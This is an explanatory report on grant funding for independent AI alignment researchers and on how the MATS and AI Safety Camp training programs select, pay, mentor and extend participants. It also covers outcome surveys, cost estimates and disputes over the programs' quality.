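# MATS, AI Safety Camp and the route into grant-funded independent alignment research

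## Independent alignment researchers, their funders and the two programs

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, and to find out when the systems do not. The work includes mathematics about how goal-directed systems behave, and experiments in which researchers train language models, study their internal workings and test them for deception.

An independent alignment researcher works without an employer or a university post. A charitable fund pays a stipend for a fixed period, often three to twelve months, and when the money runs out the researcher applies for more or takes a job. Many independent researchers first went through a training program. The two most common are MATS, which brings people to Berkeley and London to work under an established researcher, and AI Safety Camp, which puts them into online project teams for a few months.

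Independent research offers flexibility, but Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *April 2023*, a payout report of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), that their grantees get no health insurance, office or operations support, and often have less financial security than employees. The LTFF was for years a main source of these stipends, and its managers did not think independent research suited everyone. The fund's next report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, covers May 2023 to March 2024 and describes how the managers compared paying tuition for Gabriel Mukobi, a master's student at Stanford, with supporting a typical MATS graduate. They judged that the degree had smaller personal downsides than independent research, since universities tend to offer more social support and better safeguards for mental health. The managers also disagreed about long periods of solitary work. Some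 first wanted evidence that no organisation would suit the applicant, while others distrusted the incentives inside established institutions, especially academia.

### How a stipend grant works

A stipend grant goes to a named person and covers living costs, and sometimes computing costs, for a stated number of months. In December 2023 the LTFF gave David Udell one worth $80,000. Zhang and colleagues describe it in one sentence, as a one-year stipend and compute budget (money to rent processors for experiments) for full-time technical alignment research.

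Applicants to the LTFF wrote a short description of the work and drew up a budget. Coefficient Giving is a large philanthropic funder that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Applicants for its *Career development and transition funding* send a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV of up to two pages and their academic transcripts. Some also have a short video interview. These applications are very short for what may be a year's income, so decisions must depend heavily on what the evaluators already know, or can find out, about the applicant.

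*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, written by two managers of the Long-Term Future Fund and dated August 2023, describes how the fund decided on applications. For each application, one manager served as principal investigator, assessed its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score exceeded a threshold, which had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5 but had risen to 2.9 that summer, when money was short. Most of the managers had other jobs. The fund's later post, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, explains that it preferred managers who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations, and less on grants.

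The managers were not really looking for consensus, even though they used an average score. Zhang and colleagues write that they tended to favor a grant when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, because a few large successes would justify the whole portfolio. A manager could also support a grant without believing in the research. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated several grants to the alignment researcher Alexander Turner, strongly disagreed with most of the directions Turner had chosen but still counted the grants among the fund's best of recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from an approach he thought fruitless, and Habryka considered that kind of surprise especially worth funding. An applicant with a track record could therefore win a grant for an agenda the fund doubted. Newcomers had less past work to offset such doubts, which is one reason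 a training program might matter.

Bergal and colleagues describe how the manager then set the amount. The rule of thumb was to offer roughly 70% of what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to live. If the applicant's request was close to that figure, the manager usually accepted it. Otherwise, the manager considered an adjustment, more readily downwards than upwards, and the fund's chair and the director of EA Funds (the group of charitable funds to which the LTFF belonged) then reviewed the result. Habryka reasoned that lower pay would lose talented people to industry, while higher pay would attract applicants who wanted a salary with little supervision. Habryka also thought that self-employed people need some 20 to 40% more than employees, to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration. A stipend at 70% of an industry salary is therefore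 a pay cut of more than 30%. Under the 70% rule, Udell's $80,000 would have corresponded to an industry salary of about $114,000 if it had all been stipend, but some of it was for computing.

Grant sizes varied widely. In the same eleven months, John Wentworth, an established theorist, received $200,000 for a year, while Artem Karpov received $1,739 for six months of self-study and work on an AI Safety Camp project. Yuxiao Li's grant for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside neural networks) consisted of a $35,000 stipend and $10,000 for computing.

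The fund required little of grantees at the end of a grant. It expected full-time work, and many grant descriptions named something the grantee would produce. Nicky Pochinkov was to publish a year's results on LessWrong, an online forum, and Bart Bussmann was to spend two months testing whether alignment research suited him and then write a reflection on it. Grantees also sent progress reports. Mukobi's listed several publications and offers from four of six PhD programs, and he did not need the whole grant because he had finished his degree early.

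Researchers faced a more serious test when they applied again. Logan Smith passed it repeatedly, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. One of the fictional but representative cases the fund wrote for donors was a further $85,000 for a computer science PhD whose earlier grant had brought no substantial results. The managers placed it among the projects they would fund only if they had enough money to return to their old, lower threshold.

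The 2023 grant was Udell's second. In October 2022, the LTFF had awarded Udell $100,000 for a year of work with Team Shard, a research group. Bergal and colleagues record that this was to follow "SERI MATS", the program's name at the time, but the 2023 entry contains no reference to any program. Searching grant descriptions for the program's name will therefore undercount MATS alumni.

### Who pays

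The LTFF specialised in small, early grants. It made 263 grants averaging $34,600 between March 2022 and March 2023, and more than 820 from 2017 until it closed, worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds. The fund closed in August 2026. Its successor, EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, also accepts applications from individuals and typically grants between $10,000 and $150,000.

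Coefficient Giving is a larger funder. Its technical AI safety team alone made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to a notice in MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Under its old name, it also provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. Its career development program pays individuals directly for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study or a period of exploration. The program aims to move people into useful careers, so open-ended research qualifies only if it serves that aim. One recipient, Bryce Cai, planned to spend three to six months on introductory alignment projects, but instead took an internship at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and now works there full-time. Coefficient Giving may turn down promising applicants who have found equivalent support elsewhere. It also requires recipients to report any other income, and may change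 the grant as a result.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), whose best-known donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommends grants to registered charities and, in a few countries, to companies. To apply, a lone researcher must first reach an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that receives and manages the money for the researcher. A full round takes six to eight months, though a faster track, Speculation Grants, usually brings an answer within about a month. The fund itself requires no reports afterwards. It is a poor fit for most people fresh from a training program and has probably mattered more to them through the programs it supports. By July 2022 it had given AI Safety Camp $130,000, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp*.

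Manifund conducts the whole funding process in public. Researchers post proposals on its website, and donors decide whether to back them, much as on Kickstarter. Some of the money comes through regrantors, who know the field and have their own budgets to give away, usually in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. They can approach researchers who have not applied anywhere. In July 2023, two regrantors gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who had been working independently for six months, and this paid for another six. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* includes the grant among its successes, though it is an appeal to donors and so focuses on grants that turned out well. In all, Manifund has funded 520 projects with $18 million.

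The funders of individual researchers have also paid for the programs. The LTFF gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022 and gave $72,500 for AI Safety Camp participants' stipends that December. A later grant from the same fund to a program's graduate is therefore weaker evidence of the program's quality than a job offer from an employer with no stake in the program.

### AI Safety Camp and MATS

AI Safety Camp is more than three years older than MATS. A group of international volunteers planned it over video calls, and their proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, scheduled a small trial in Gran Canaria for 12–22 April 2018. They wanted to give people who were unsure about research a way to try it without the time and cost of a master's degree or a PhD, though they did not regard the camp as a full replacement for either. The camp has since moved online. Its organisers now call it ["part incubator and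 part talent funnel"](), because some projects outlive the camp and become organisations.

The phrase comes from AI Safety Camp's appeal to donors for its eleventh edition, which ran from January to April 2026. Each participant joined a pre-selected project led by the person who had proposed it. Participants were to work ten hours a week and attend a weekly meeting, according to *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* in the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's event listings.

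MATS, originally short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, began in the winter of 2021–22 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $195,000 for the program, which then lasted two months and had students work on alignment problems under a mentor. By the second round, in summer 2022, SERI was bringing participants to Berkeley, and the mentors included Evan Hubinger, Beth Barnes and John Wentworth, who later received the LTFF's $200,000 stipend. Independent researchers have taught in the program as well as graduated from it.

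MATS is now an independent charity and has had 631 participants, whom it calls fellows. Fellows receive $1,250 a week, or $15,000 over the twelve-week main program. That is equivalent to $65,000 a year, somewhat less than Udell's grant, but MATS also provides housing or a housing stipend, lunches and dinners, and $2,000 a week for computing.

| | AI Safety Camp | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| First edition | April 2018 | Winter 2021–22 |
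| Length | Three months | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6–12 months |
| Hours | About 10 a week | Full-time |
| Place | Online | Berkeley and London |
| Pay | Stipends in 2023, from an LTFF grant | $1,250 a week, plus housing, meals and computing |
| Supervision | A project lead | A mentor and a research manager |
| Meant for | Students and early-career researchers | Researchers of varied backgrounds who want to enter the field |

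Other programs include ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering; SPAR, which pairs part-time participants with mentors; and PIBBSS, which draws on the study of intelligent behaviour in nature.

People usually get a stipend by completing a program, doing some months of further research and then applying for a grant. After the grant, they get a renewal, take a job, start a PhD or found an organisation. Udell went from MATS to a first grant and then a second. Johannes Treutlein went from the summer 2022 cohort to a PhD at Berkeley and has worked at the AI company Anthropic since 2024. Jesse Hoogland, another MATS alumnus, directs Timaeus, a research organisation that started with $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors. MATS features Treutlein and Hoogland on its website, so their careers are examples of where the route can lead but don't show how often it leads there.

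A grant can also come before MATS. In September 2023 the LTFF gave Codruta Lugoj $7,537 for four months of study, with MATS as a possible next step. Bloom had six months of LTFF funding and then the Manifund grant before joining MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

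## How MATS selects, mentors and extends its fellows

### Selection

Until recently, each MATS mentor chose fellows from applicants who had answered that mentor's own questions, which were often hard. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants, about 15%, but individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues' *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The staff knew that the questions would discourage some good candidates, but they preferred that risk to admitting weak ones, because mentors' time was scarce and most mentors would otherwise have spent it on their own research. The summer before, one mentor accepted nobody because they found no applicant good enough, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues' review of that program.

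By summer 2026 MATS had five times as many applicants, and it reviewed them centrally for the first time. The detailed figures come from a website, generated on 10 May 2026, that names no author or publisher. It draws on MATS's internal application records and mentor evaluations, and it recommends changes for the next round of selection. Its cohort size also matches the 120 fellows and 100 mentors that MATS announced on its own site. Attributing it to MATS (2026) is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one. The numbers below are from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

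| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, an interview or a ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did the first screen and removed fewer than one applicant in ten. A language model also scored the next stage against written rubrics, and about 60% of the remaining applicants went no further. Three-quarters of the pool had applied to the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI systems. These applicants each received a single score:

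score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The mark for technical execution was itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). The mark for research skills counted in full if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, at 85% if adjacent and at 60% if distant. An applicant with the same mark on everything would therefore lose a fifth of the total if their research had been in a distant field. This conflicts a little with MATS's wish to find people whom traditional pipelines overlook.

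A stream is one mentor's (or mentor team's) research agenda and the fellows chosen for it. Each stream then reviewed its applicants, tested or interviewed some of them, and ranked its favourites. The 63 ranked applicants who got no offer went on a waiting list.

MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compares the scores with the streams' rankings. In random pairs of one empirical applicant whom a stream ranked and one whom no stream ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 82% of the time. This overstates how well the scores matched the streams' choices, because most low scorers never reached a stream that could have ranked them. Among applicants who did reach the streams, the figure was 68%, compared with 50% by chance. Streams also differed in the skills they wanted, with interpretability mentors favouring mathematics and research skills, and mentors working on AI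 control (ways to use a model safely even if it cannot be trusted) favouring software engineering and soft skills.

It is harder to establish whether the process picks people who then do well at MATS. MATS has no mentor evaluations yet for the summer 2026 cohort, and those from earlier cohorts are discouraging. For several cohorts MATS gave applicants a general programming test from the company CodeSignal. Over three cohorts, high scores predicted admission but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. This may be partly because mentors rated only admitted applicants, most of whom had done well on the test. The analysis nonetheless recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. The whole application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts, and those ratings mostly reflected one overall impression of the fellow.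 For people near the cutoff, at least, a rejection from MATS is weak evidence about how they would have done there. MATS encourages them to reapply and has often accepted people after several attempts.

The process changed again for the cohort that starts in January 2027. The first application included a 20-minute reasoning test and asked for the names of two references. Empirical applicants who advanced then took one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, with three to five hours for the coding test. Mentors ranked applicants, applicants ranked streams, and MATS used both rankings to match them. Applicants need explicit permission to use language models to write any part of the application. MATS used language models for much of the grading in summer 2026.

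Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has mentored about 60 fellows, runs a separate selection process. In the winter of 2023–24, Nanda gave 30 people a month of remote training that ended with a research sprint in pairs, then chose 10 of them based mainly on their work in the sprint.

### Mentors, research managers and peers

The autumn 2026 program ended on 4 December after ten weeks. MATS offered fellows their travel costs, $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month for computing. The winter 2027 program will last twelve weeks and pay $6,400 a month, with up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects.

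In summer 2023, fellows received $6,400 a month, or about $40 an hour for a 40-hour week. MATS and AI Safety Support, the charity that then paid the stipends, reduced the rate to $30 for the following winter after surveying alumni. On average, respondents said they would have come for $13.50 an hour, and about a third said they would have come for nothing. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that such answers run low because the survey missed people who had turned down the program over the stipend. The lower rate made room for about 18 more fellows.

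Mentors provide research direction and technical judgement. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, and in the winter of 2023–24 the median fellow got two hours. One biosecurity mentor offered two half-hour meetings a week and warned applicants, "I will not debug code." Mentors differ a good deal in how much of the research direction they set. In summer 2023 about a quarter of fellows had complete control over it, another quarter received a project or picked one from a list, and the rest fell somewhere between. In the Anthropic stream of autumn 2026, researchers pitched projects at the start, fellows had about a week to try some out, and whoever had pitched a project became its main mentor.

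Fellows in the winter of 2023–24 rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of the program. Some got much less from it. Towards the end, one remote fellow met their mentor only once a week, for 20 to 30 minutes, and spent most of that time giving updates.

Mentors also have a strong influence on which fellows may stay on after the main program, so fellows have a reason to hide their problems from them. MATS first dealt with this by hiring coaches who kept conversations confidential. In autumn 2023, it tried having a staff member hold compulsory weekly check-ins with each fellow mentored by Ethan Perez. They discussed progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez, and the staff member summarized the answers in a report. Perez thought these notes provided almost all the value of one-to-one check-ins. MATS then turned most of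 its coaching into research management, and planned to pass information to mentors only with the fellow's consent. Fellows still lose some privacy, but mentors learn sooner when a project is stuck.

Research managers now meet most fellows and mentors every week to help with research strategy, project planning, and grant applications and their deadlines. Fellows clearly liked the meetings, but their estimates of the benefit are guesses, so it is hard to say how much difference the managers make. In the winter of 2023–24, the median fellow valued the service at $1,000, reported accomplishing 10% more because of it and also reported gaining 10 productive hours. The last two estimates do not fit together well, since 10 hours is only 2.5% of a ten-week program at 40 hours a week.

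Peers provide much of what a researcher working alone on a stipend lacks. Fellows share an office, meals and usually housing. One fellow from summer 2023 valued how quickly others told them that an approach would fail or that someone had already written about it. Some fellows collaborate across streams. The median fellow in winter 2023–24 left with five new professional connections and five potential collaborators. MATS also employs community managers, who help with conflicts and give emotional support.

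### The research plan and the next grant

Halfway through the program, each fellow writes a research plan that describes a specific project, the danger from AI it addresses, and how it might reduce that danger. The program ends with a symposium where fellows present their work to each other and to local researchers, traditionally in ten-minute talks.

The plan has also served as a draft grant proposal. Rocket and colleagues give this as one of three reasons for requiring it in summer 2023, and many fellows reused parts of it when they applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated grants for the fund, held a workshop on how it made decisions. At the start of that summer, 70% of fellows felt unconfident about writing grant proposals, and at the end 80% felt confident. Not everyone took the plan seriously. Some fellows already had funding or did not intend to stay on, and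 some mentors told their fellows to get on with their research instead.

During the winter 2023–24 program, grant writing was among the obstacles to an alignment career that shrank most for fellows, while funding became a larger obstacle. Teaching fellows to apply for grants did not give funders more to spend, and the LTFF had been short of money only months before. Fellows may also have overestimated at the start how much funding was available. More than 60% still considered their publication record an obstacle when they left.

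### Who pays for the extension

Ten weeks is rarely long enough to finish a paper, so MATS lets fellows apply for an extension phase with more independence and less of the mentor's time. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* records an early grant for this phase. In October 2022, the AI company Conjecture received $457,380 to provide offices and operations support for a London extension.

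Fellows generally needed a stipend grant from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy to cover their living costs. MATS also treated the grant as a credential, because it meant someone outside the program had judged the research. Getting a grant was a condition of staying on, so many fellows sought their first one while still at MATS.

| Main program | Length of extension | Main grounds for admission | Applicants accepted | Source |
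|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | About 4 months | Mentor's endorsement, grade for research plan, outside funding | 25 of 33 | Rocket and colleagues |
| Winter 2023–24 | 4 months | Mentor's endorsement, grade for research plan, outside funding | 36 of 50 | Rocket and colleagues |
| Winter 2024–25 | 4 months | Mentor's endorsement, outside funding | Not yet known at the time of the call | MATS |
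| Summer 2025 | 6–12 months | Mentor's endorsement, double-blind review of research plan | Not yet known at the time of the call | MATS |
| Autumn 2026 | 6–12 months, funded | Strong research potential | About 80% in recent cohorts | MATS |

MATS dropped the requirement for outside funding from its calls for applications between September 2024 and March 2025, and by January 2026 it was advertising a "fully-funded" extension. However, in one version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* with dates for the winter 2026 program, MATS still told fellows to secure their own funding midway through. That version also contains text left over from summer 2025, so it may have been out of date.

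Most of the money probably comes from Coefficient Giving. In October 2024, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it recommended an early grant of $709,567 to AI Safety Support so that up to 10 mentors and fellows could continue their research, according to *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* by Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on its recommendation. Other grants supported the program as a whole. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,381,609 to AI Safety Support in May 2024, and a month later MATS itself received $3,382,029, according to Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. In December, a further $660,000 went towards the winter cohort's research expenses, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses*.

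MATS reportedly received a much larger grant, of $23,648,000 over two years, in May 2025. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* reproduces what looks like Open Philanthropy's description of the grant, but the wiki is a third party and marks the entry "Failed source check". The description is of general support, with no mention of the extension. MATS had already dropped outside funding from its call two months earlier, so the grant could have prompted the new rule only if MATS knew it was coming, though it could easily have paid for the rule afterwards. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, has since called the program "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" and put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800.

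The share of fellows entering the extension rose from 42% in summer 2023 (25 of 60) to 57% the next winter (36 of 63), and MATS now puts it at about 75%. The acceptance rate has barely changed, so the increase comes mainly from a larger share of fellows applying. Funded places give fellows an obvious reason to apply, but the share applying had already risen from 55% to 79% when fellows still had to get their own grants.

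The new rule also lets a fellow do well over a year of research at MATS before any outside funder examines it. Double-blind review of the plan replaces some of that scrutiny, but MATS now both runs the program and decides whose research deserves more money.

### What happened to the spring 2024 extension fellows

MATS followed up with the 36 fellows who entered the extension in April 2024, when the old rule still applied. Their extension lasted four months, and all 36 worked full-time and nobody dropped out. Just under half worked from a shared office, the London Initiative for Safe AI, while a few worked in Berkeley and the rest worked remotely. Mentors were less involved than in the main program, which made research managers more useful. Some fellows found the independence isolating.

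Sixteen fellows answered a survey near the end, and 18, half the cohort, answered a survey or gave an interview about five months after the extension. Each person therefore accounts for almost six percentage points in the later results, and those who did not reply may have fared differently.

About 75% of the group had published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. The study's figures for peer-reviewed work conflict. According to its summary, 57% of those who published had a paper accepted at a conference, or about 43% of the whole group. According to the body, 57% of the whole group had a peer-reviewed paper. The lower figure is safer to use. Either way, many fellows had produced something a funder or employer could read, and several said the extension was the only part of MATS in which they had done so.

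Five months on, 33% of respondents were doing independent research and 22% were in PhD programs. One person had co-founded a safety organisation, Decode Research. The share at technical safety organisations is 6% in the summary, but the body lists about 17% at "established orgs". The 17% may include other kinds of employer, so 6%, or one person, is the better figure for safety organisations. In all, 61% were working on AI safety full-time.

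Another three people (17%) had no paid work. MATS considered this a partial failure of its efforts to prepare fellows for what comes after the program. It found that people got stuck when they had no backup plan or lacked the technical skills and experience employers wanted. It proposed more career coaching and identifying at-risk fellows earlier.

Few respondents ended up where they had planned. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, were a common first choice, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join one and did. One person joined a frontier lab in a technical job unrelated to safety, and at least one who had hoped to join a lab was out of work. PhDs were easier to get, and two people started or continued one as planned. Several others were between positions or doing independent research while they looked for a permanent job, so the 33% includes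 people for whom independent research was a stopgap.

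## How AI Safety Camp works and what it produces

AI Safety Camp spends far less on each participant than MATS does. Its staff choose the projects, and the people who proposed those projects choose their own teams.

### From proposal to team

For its 11th edition, AI Safety Camp invited people with some research experience to propose a project, original or not, by 28 September 2025. A year of a PhD, an internship at a safety organisation, or a completed program such as MATS or the camp itself was enough. People who wanted to campaign against harmful AI development needed experience overseeing such work, or a solid plan for recruiting teammates who had it.

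The organisers then helped applicants turn their ideas into plans. The organiser whose views best matched the proposal commented on it, and everyone who applied on time could count on at least one call. Applicants had until 19 October to revise, and the organisers judged only the revised version. Robert Kralisch, who handles the research projects, gave feedback on 31 proposals and accepted 19, according to AI Safety Camp's appeal for matched donations. Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates projects to stop or pause AI, expected to have ten projects.

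AI Safety Camp advertised 27 projects and took applications from team members until 23 November. In one, Adrians Skapars wanted to find out when probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, fail to catch worrying behaviour. In another, a video-maker called Dr Waku planned a YouTube channel about losing control of AI, with a target of 1,000 subscribers. Each lead reviewed the applications for their own project and picked the team. Leads had to work the same ten hours a week as their teams. Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)* gives the camp's dates as 10 January to 27 April 2026, with final presentations at an online conference.

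Seven team members from the camp's tenth edition led or co-led projects in the eleventh. One of them, Ihor Kendiukhov, went from a team studying how language models update their beliefs to leading a project on AI control.

### Project leads and the low bar

MATS mentors are mostly established researchers, while an AI Safety Camp project lead can be unknown in the field. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, defended this arrangement in January 2024, when the camp was close to shutting down. Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) had asked for donations in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, and some readers doubted that the camp deserved them. (Ellen posts under the name Remmelt.)

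Linsefors replied that a lead's job is to suggest a project, write the plan and run it. Leads may teach their teammates but don't have to, and running one project is much easier than mentoring someone in general. The camp therefore doesn't compete with MATS for a small pool of well-known mentors. Leads get help with work they already want to do, and the ten-hour rule partly makes up for their inexperience. Some leads do act as mentors. In the tenth edition, the theorist Abram Demski lectured almost every week and met each teammate individually.

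Linsefors accepted that the camp's participants are less talented on average than MATS fellows. But Linsefors argued that anyone who thinks only programs like MATS are worth running must believe both that only the top talent matters and that MATS never rejects anyone worth accepting. Linsefors suspected that the first belief was wrong and thought the second absurd. MATS's own data support Linsefors's doubts about its selection, since its application scores have predicted mentors' later ratings poorly. It is still unclear whether the people MATS misses end up at the camp, and whether three part-time months help them much.

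Tristan Williams, who led a project in the ninth edition, said that SPAR would probably have wanted a more experienced lead, while the camp mainly judged the idea. Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later returned as a lead, found that the weekly meetings kept the work from slipping. Leong also wanted the camp to filter projects more strictly, because newcomers can't easily tell which directions are worth their time. Linsefors answered that every project already needed a plausible explanation of how it would reduce the danger from AI. But the organisers do accept some projects they don't consider a priority. One participant in the eighth edition regretted joining.

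### What teams produced in 2025

The tenth edition of AI Safety Camp received 405 applications for 32 projects, and the camp has published summaries of the projects' results. One team tested whether probes could detect deception in language models. It found probes competitive with the usual method of asking another language model to judge, and produced a workshop submission in about six weeks. The team then won computing time for further experiments.

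Kendiukhov's team, led by Sohaib Imran, studied whether models revise their beliefs as probability theory requires when they see new evidence. They devised a measure of this, applied it to five model families, and found that larger and more capable models were more consistent. Demski's project produced recorded lectures and a revised paper, and two of the four teammates became co-authors.

Other projects produced less or had a different aim. One interpretability team got stuck training a tool it needed and reported inconclusive results from another experiment. The Stop AI team made short videos and handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week. The choice of project matters a good deal for someone who wants to apply for a research stipend afterwards, because a co-authored paper would help them much more than a flyering campaign.

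### Arb Research's estimate

The most detailed study of the camp's effects is a 2024 assessment by the consultancy Arb Research. The camp commissioned it, and Arb's directors, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, are both alumni. Leech stepped back and gave the main role to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, but Yagudin is a co-author. Leech also appears in the study as a typical example of the survey respondents for whom the camp was pivotal. Ellen agreed that readers should take the report "with a grain of salt".

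Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants from every edition and got 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. Four respondents (five in another passage of their write-up) called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Since people with strong feelings are more likely to answer a survey, the researchers also searched public records to trace 101 participants from camps 4 to 6, which were all online and old enough for later work to have appeared.

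They found 21 people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project and its sequels. Removing those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left eight, or 7.9% of the participants examined, who had plausibly changed course because of the camp. From this Holton estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers who otherwise would not have.

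With only eight people, sampling error alone would allow a rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The larger problem is that some of the eight would have published without the camp, since people apply because AI safety already interests them. The study did not follow rejected applicants, who would have provided a rough comparison.

To get a cost, Arb took the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and assumed 100 participants:

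cost per new researcher = yearly budget ÷ (100 × share who become researchers)

| Yearly budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Arb's headline estimate of $12,000–30,000 per new researcher pairs the cheaper camp with the lower success rate and the more expensive camp with the higher one, as if the extra money would double the rate. Much of that money is for stipends, and the study has no evidence on whether stipends produce more researchers. Pairing each cost with each rate gives the full range of $6,000–60,000. Arb also calculated a minimum rate of 1.6% by counting only the four survey respondents as successes among all 249 participants. At that rate, a new researcher would cost between about $37,000 and $187,000.

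For comparison, the study found that the LTFF's grants for "upskilling" (study and practice) averaged $53,000 a year. Arb assumed, in the LTFF's favor, that every such grant creates a researcher who would not otherwise have existed, and the camp still looked at least as cheap.

The two figures measure different things, however. The $53,000 is an annual rate, and many of these grants last only a few months. A four-month grant at that rate costs less than $18,000, well inside the camp's range. The camp also works with people at an earlier stage, so a participant who decides to become a researcher may then need an upskilling grant, which adds to the camp's cost. Neither figure accounts for how good the resulting researchers are, which Arb did not try to measure.

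The survey has a little evidence on grants. Of 20 respondents, 14 had mentioned their camp work in later applications, and two of those thought it had been crucial to getting grants and safety jobs.

### Who got the later grants

The organisers count 43 jobs in AI safety and ten new organisations among their alumni's achievements, although they consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance. They also say that camp projects went on to receive $1.4 million in grants. The itemised list in AI Safety Camp's appeal for its 11th edition adds up to $1,378,000, in thousands of dollars as follows:

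| Project | Edition | Survival and Flourishing Fund | LTFF | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Proposals for High-Risk AI | 8 | 184 | 0 | 410 | 594 |
| AGI Inherent Non-Safety | 7 | 305 | 0 | 0 | 305 |
| Modelling Cooperation | 3 | 216 | 0 | 24 | 240 |
| Modularity | 6 | 0 | 125 | 0 | 125 |
| Multi-Objective Alignment | 5 | 0 | 26 | 20 | 46 |
| Bounded Rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
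| Five smaller projects | 4–6, 9 | 10 | 28 | 0 | 38 |
| **Total** | | **715** | **179** | **484** | **1,378** |

The top three projects received 83% of the money. One of them was Ellen's own project, which received $305,000. It tries to show that people could never control a sufficiently advanced AI well enough to keep it safe. Ellen was already running the camp, so this grant is poor evidence that the camp turns newcomers into researchers whom funders will support. Without this grant, the total is $1,073,000, more than half of which went to a single policy project.

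The list also contains little that resembles a stipend for an independent alignment researcher. Just over half the money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to organisations. The LTFF provided only 13%, and most of that went to one project, Modularity. Two of the ninth edition's 26 projects are on the list, with $10,000 each, but the projects from that edition had had no more than about a year to raise money. Some grants may be missing from the list. Lucius Bushnaq, who attended the sixth edition, recalled that the organisers had no record of his team's LTFF grant until he told them about it.

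### The dispute over quality

By then the LTFF had become less keen on the camp itself. Oliver Habryka evaluated it for the fund, probably for the 2023 edition, and recommended against a grant. Habryka looked at the leads and teams, because the camp was coming to depend more on them, and was unexcited by almost all of them. Funding only the promising ones was an option, but there were too few. Habryka still approved of the LTFF's earlier grants to the camp, but thought the leads had become so much worse that past camps were a poor guide to future ones. The fund had nonetheless paid for participants' stipends in December 2022, so either the other managers disagreed or Habryka was assessing a different application.

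The 101 participants in Arb's study attended camps 4 to 6, before the change that worried Habryka, so even a perfect estimate for those years would not show how good the later camps are.

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, criticised the camp in a public comment on Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors' appeal. Kwa thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason not to support it. Kwa argued that MATS had become more prestigious and would attract the best applicants, and that only two of the papers the camp advertised dated from 2022 or later, neither of which had appeared at a top conference. Kwa also objected to Arb's method of counting researchers, because a few people produce most of the valuable research, and preferred to add up the value of recent alumni's work. Kwa was 90% sure that some of Forrest Landry's writing, which Ellen had promoted, was "obvious crankery",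 and worried that Ellen could not tell good research from bad.

Kwa later softened two of these points but did not withdraw the overall criticism. In one edit, Kwa explained that the remark about Ellen was not an attack on character and conceded that Ellen might have contributed substantially to the camp's success. In another, Kwa directed readers to a reply in which Linsefors said that most of the camp's value lies in what participants learn, and that the list of papers left out everything alumni published later.

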